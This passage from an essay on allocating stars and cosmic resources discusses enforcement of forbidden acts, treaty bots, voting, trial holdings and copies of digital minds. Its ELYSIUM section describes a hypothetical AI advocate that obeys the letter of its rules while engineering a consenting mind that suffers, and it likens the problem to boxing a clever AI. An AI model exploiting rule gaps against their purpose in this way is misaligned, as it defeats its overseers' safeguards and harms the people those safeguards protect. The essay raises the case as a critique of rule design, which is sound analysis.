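
Someone still has to write the list, and "suffering" is hard to define for a digital mind. Dalrymple hopes that the right definitions will be short and that many people can check them line by line, as Google's engineers check the company's code. But a definition of suffering may still be wrong even if reviewers catch every slip in it.

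The body also has to enforce the list 300 light-years away. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a digital inspector that would have full access to private computers, report whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of everything else. The paper also describes "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to enforce an agreement. A treaty bot could travel with the community and stop a crime without waiting centuries for orders. But one party might hide a flaw in the bot that the other could not find, and better cryptography might help people conceal what their computers were doing. A bot that nobody could tamper with would also be dangerous, because it would keep enforcing any mistake in the list.

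### Can a hostile agent obey every rule?

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give every person a separate utopia, designed by an AI advocate that acts on that person's extrapolated values. A few baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and prevent people from using their utopias as weapons. Thomas Cederborg, who devised the example of the fanatics and the heretics, argues that even perfect enforcement of such rules would not protect people.

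In his example, Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture any mind it creates, and each mind must enthusiastically consent to being created. So the advocate designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become after certain experiences. OldSteve consents because he thinks he has a moral duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of how his mind works, though nobody does anything to him. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as a version of himself, but the advocate has broken no rule and can make as many copies as it likes.

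Bostrom and Shulman's principles would close this gap. They advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would consent to exist, because a designer can engineer the consent. This would not satisfy Cederborg, since an agent much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could find gaps that no human would notice. He compares the problem to keeping a clever AI in a box, where it is safer not to build an AI that wants to get out.

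Roko answered that the advocates would be dangerous only if they were far more capable than the AI systems policing them. But AI systems that only enforce the written rules have no reason to stop something the rules allow, however capable they are. They would have to understand the rules' purpose and act on it, and Cederborg notes that the proposal included no such AI system.

Roko then suggested keeping Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. If Bob already knows Steve, someone would have to erase Bob's memories of him and of every conversation about him, and the two old friends might no longer know why they once nearly stopped speaking. The advocate would still want to punish any heretics it could find, and it might infer from other evidence that Steve was one.

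Roko also suggested letting people stop a computation they object to by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed. Roko expected this to encourage bargaining, because both sides lose. Cederborg replied that people with modest needs lose almost nothing. If everyone has an equal share, ten people can each give up nine-tenths of theirs and destroy the entire shares of nine others. Each of the ten would keep a tenth of a share, which may be all they wanted.

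Cederborg's argument is strongest when an agent is hostile and much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules, and weaker when a community's leaders beat children, because an inspector with a short list of things to check would notice the beatings. A use-based limit therefore makes it less important to judge a claimant's values, but a body that hands out very powerful AI systems still has to ask whom those systems will want to hurt.

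Rules can require things as well as ban them. Roko cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who imagined a world of many self-governing communities in which a representative of the central government teaches every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave. Such a class would help the children of the star system more than most bans would, if the teacher lived there and was free from the control of the founder's followers, and if a ship was available.

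### A vote before a star

The deciding body could let every claimant argue and vote but require each one to prove itself before it controlled a star. Germany made a similar distinction when it cut off Die Heimat's state funding without banning the party. People who are refused a star can still use their votes to try to change the decision, so the refusal wrongs them less.

This makes refusing the star easier to justify. Earlier, j, the separate wrong of refusing a harmless claimant, was 3 units, so r was 58/5, or 11.6. If a vote reduces j to 1, r rises to 58/3, or about 19. That is just above the break-even value, so the body should now presume exclusion from stars because it presumes inclusion in politics.

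A minority with abhorrent values can also do damage through its votes. If it has 50 of 1,000 voters, it loses whenever the rest agree, but if the rest split 490 to 460, the 50 decide the result and can trade their votes for a star. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests deciding smaller questions one at a time, which would limit how much a faction could win in any single bargain but give it more chances to bargain. The body could protect itself better by putting the list of forbidden acts beyond the reach of ordinary votes and by not letting claimants vote on their own requests.

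A voice may be worth very little to a small group, since 40,000 votes will hardly ever change a result in a galaxy of trillions. The community would gain more from a say in how the body establishes facts. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people who are sure they are right have reason to support impartial methods of inquiry before anyone knows the results. If its members believe that the people who left are lying, they should welcome a neutral investigation. But Bostrom and Shulman also expect that some believers will reject any method that contradicts their dogmas.

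### Small shares first

A body that finds a star too much to risk could give the community's 40,000 members a fantastically good life now, in a nearby habitat, and decide about stars later. This would meet the minimum that Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest for everyone. They think there is also a plausible but weaker case for giving each person at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. If that universe has ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a quadrillionth of it is a million stars. The community would then be entitled to 40 billion stars, though it has asked for only one.

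Suppose the body gives a small holding to all 481 claimants with unclear reports, of whom 25 are abhorrent and 456 are benign, and after a trial period gives a star to each one that passes. Each benign claimant loses 2 per cent of a star's value by waiting, and the trial wrongly fails 5 per cent of them. If a wrongful exclusion counts as a loss of 1 unit, the total loss is about 32 units (456 × 0.07). The table shows how many of the 25 abhorrent claimants the trial would have to detect to do better than both defaults.

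| Cost ratio, r | Cheaper default for the 481 | Cost of that default | Abhorrent claimants the trial must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit them | 25 | Even 25 would be too few |
| 5 | Admit them | 125 | 7 |
| 10 | Admit them | 250 | 4 |
| 18 | Admit them | 450 | 2 |
| 30 | Refuse them | 456 | 11 |
| 99 | Refuse them | 456 | 21 |

The trial is easiest to justify when r is about 18, because both defaults then lead to large and nearly equal losses. A body that is sure wrongful inclusion would be catastrophic needs a far better trial. If cruel communities also did 5 per cent of their eventual harm during the trial, then when r is 30 the trial would have to detect 13 of them instead of 11.

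Leaders who already beat dissenters will probably also do so during a trial on a small moon, but leaders who are waiting to start until they have a star will not. If 15 of the 25 abhorrent communities wait, the trial can catch at most 10. That is enough when r is 10 or 18 but too few when r is 30. A longer trial may not help much against an AI system or a person who does not age.

The body must also be able to act on what it learns. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay about giving different parts of the universe to different values, suggests that resources in space may be much easier to defend than to capture. Bostrom and Shulman write that a society with access to such resources could soon outgrow its rivals and leave them powerless. A trial holding should therefore be nearby, with strict limits on energy and on building new probes.

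Reclaiming a holding might be cruel even if the body were able to do it. *Stratified Utopia* objects to dividing the future by time because somebody would eventually arrive to tell people that their era was over. Children who had grown up on the moon would face something similar at the end of a trial. The body could avoid evicting anyone by letting a community that failed its trial keep its small holding, under inspection, and refusing it only the star.

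Refusals can be provisional too. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, the body could reserve one for each of the 481 by leaving about one star in 200 million unsettled. It could also make every refusal expire on a fixed date unless new reviewers, who hold no stars themselves, gave fresh reasons. Expiry should lead to a new hearing, not an automatic grant. Otherwise an overworked body would repeat the mistake of the 1938 drug law, which let medicines go on sale because officials ran out of time.

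Bostrom and Shulman propose something similar for early AI systems. People may need to restrict these systems for safety, but could save copies of them and compensate them once better safeguards exist. Members of a human community cannot be stored this way, and those who die before the review get nothing from it.

### People, creeds and copies

The right default may also depend on who is claiming a share. The case for presuming inclusion is strongest for people already alive. Nobody created them to collect a share, their number is known, and even a small share could give each of them a very good life.

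An organised creed is harder to handle as a claimant because its members already have claims as individuals. If every creed also received a star, a sect of 40,000 could split into forty sects of 1,000 and ask for forty stars. The body could prevent this by giving creeds no shares and letting members pool their personal ones. Members who left would take their shares with them, which would give leaders a reason to treat members well. The body would not have to judge a creed before letting adults join it. But leaders could press members to sign their shares away, and children would be protected only if someone outside the community held their shares in trust.

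Agents made to claim shares are the hardest case for a presumption of inclusion. Shulman and Bostrom explain that digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. Suppose 1,000 claimants have equal shares and one of them makes 9,000 copies of itself. If the body presumes that the copies should be included and divides everything equally again, the original and its copies will own 90 per cent of the total.

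A presumption of exclusion would not solve this problem, because the harm comes from the number of copies, and they might all be benign and able to prove it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote in its present form or regulate the creation of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect governments would limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents deposit enough money beforehand to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, the law might also make each person share one vote with their "voting-clones".

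Sharing a single claim this way stops anyone from gaining by making copies, but it can be very unfair to the copies. Each of the 9,001 minds would have a tiny fraction of one share, even if some came to disagree with the original and wanted a different life. Shulman and Bostrom also defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They reply that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that one good test of a rule is whether we would accept it for humans who could copy themselves.

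A deposit seems fairer because whoever makes a new mind has to provide for it. If a good life takes a hundredth of a share, a claimant could make at most 99 copies, each with enough to live on, without reducing anyone else's share. The body also would not have to decide why anyone had made a new mind. This matters because families and sects raise the same problem more slowly. If the star community doubled every twenty years, it would grow from 40,000 members to about 41 million in two centuries.

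Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that one way to protect humans in a world full of digital minds would be to manufacture voters, creating a large majority of happy minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer such support. A body that allowed this for a cause it liked would find it hard to explain why the star community could not do the same.

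### A different place for each value system

The body has less need to refuse anyone if claimants want different things. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and giving 0.01 per cent to humans and the rest to the digital minds. A classical utilitarian would think the third division 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Most humans might think it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because even 0.01 per cent would make them enormously rich.

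*Stratified Utopia* applies the same idea to places. Ordinary human values, such as raising children and having friends, would govern the region near Earth. Stranger values, such as filling galaxies with as much well-being as possible, would govern distant space. In the essay's numerical example, one side values everything nearby at 100 and everything far away at 1, and the other side does the reverse. Each side gets 50.5 if they split both regions equally, but 100 if each takes the region it prefers.

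This makes a wrongful exclusion less harmful, because a claimant refused one place may be nearly as happy with another. But it may send the people with the strangest values to the places that are hardest to inspect, whereas a trial would keep doubtful claimants close by. The essay also proposes "firewalls" to stop news from the outer regions from upsetting people nearer Earth. Those people would never hear about it if a distant settlement became cruel, so someone outside the firewall would have to enforce the list of forbidden acts.

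The essay puts the chance of the whole arrangement at about 5 per cent. This is the product of four estimates: a 75 per cent chance that resources will go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that both kinds of values will have similar influence, 45 per cent that they will still want different places, and 30 per cent that the division will last.

One reader objected that some people care about what others do anywhere. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering, for example, cannot be content while others preserve it, however far away. The essay's author replied that people with this view usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The reader answered that such people and nature lovers both exist, so one side must lose something.

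In the numerical example, suppose the people who prefer distant space also lose k units if others fill the nearby region with wildlife, and half as much if others fill half of it. They would have 50.5 − k/2 units under an equal split and 100 − k if each side took the region it preferred, so separate regions are better for them as long as k is below 99. If k is 60, they end up with 40 units instead of 20.5, a large gain that still leaves them far from satisfied.

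Separation fails when two groups need the same place. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if it replaced the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Separation also does nothing for the victims of a cruel community. Moving the community to a more distant star would spare its neighbours the sight of the cruelty, but its children would suffer just as much and be harder to rescue.
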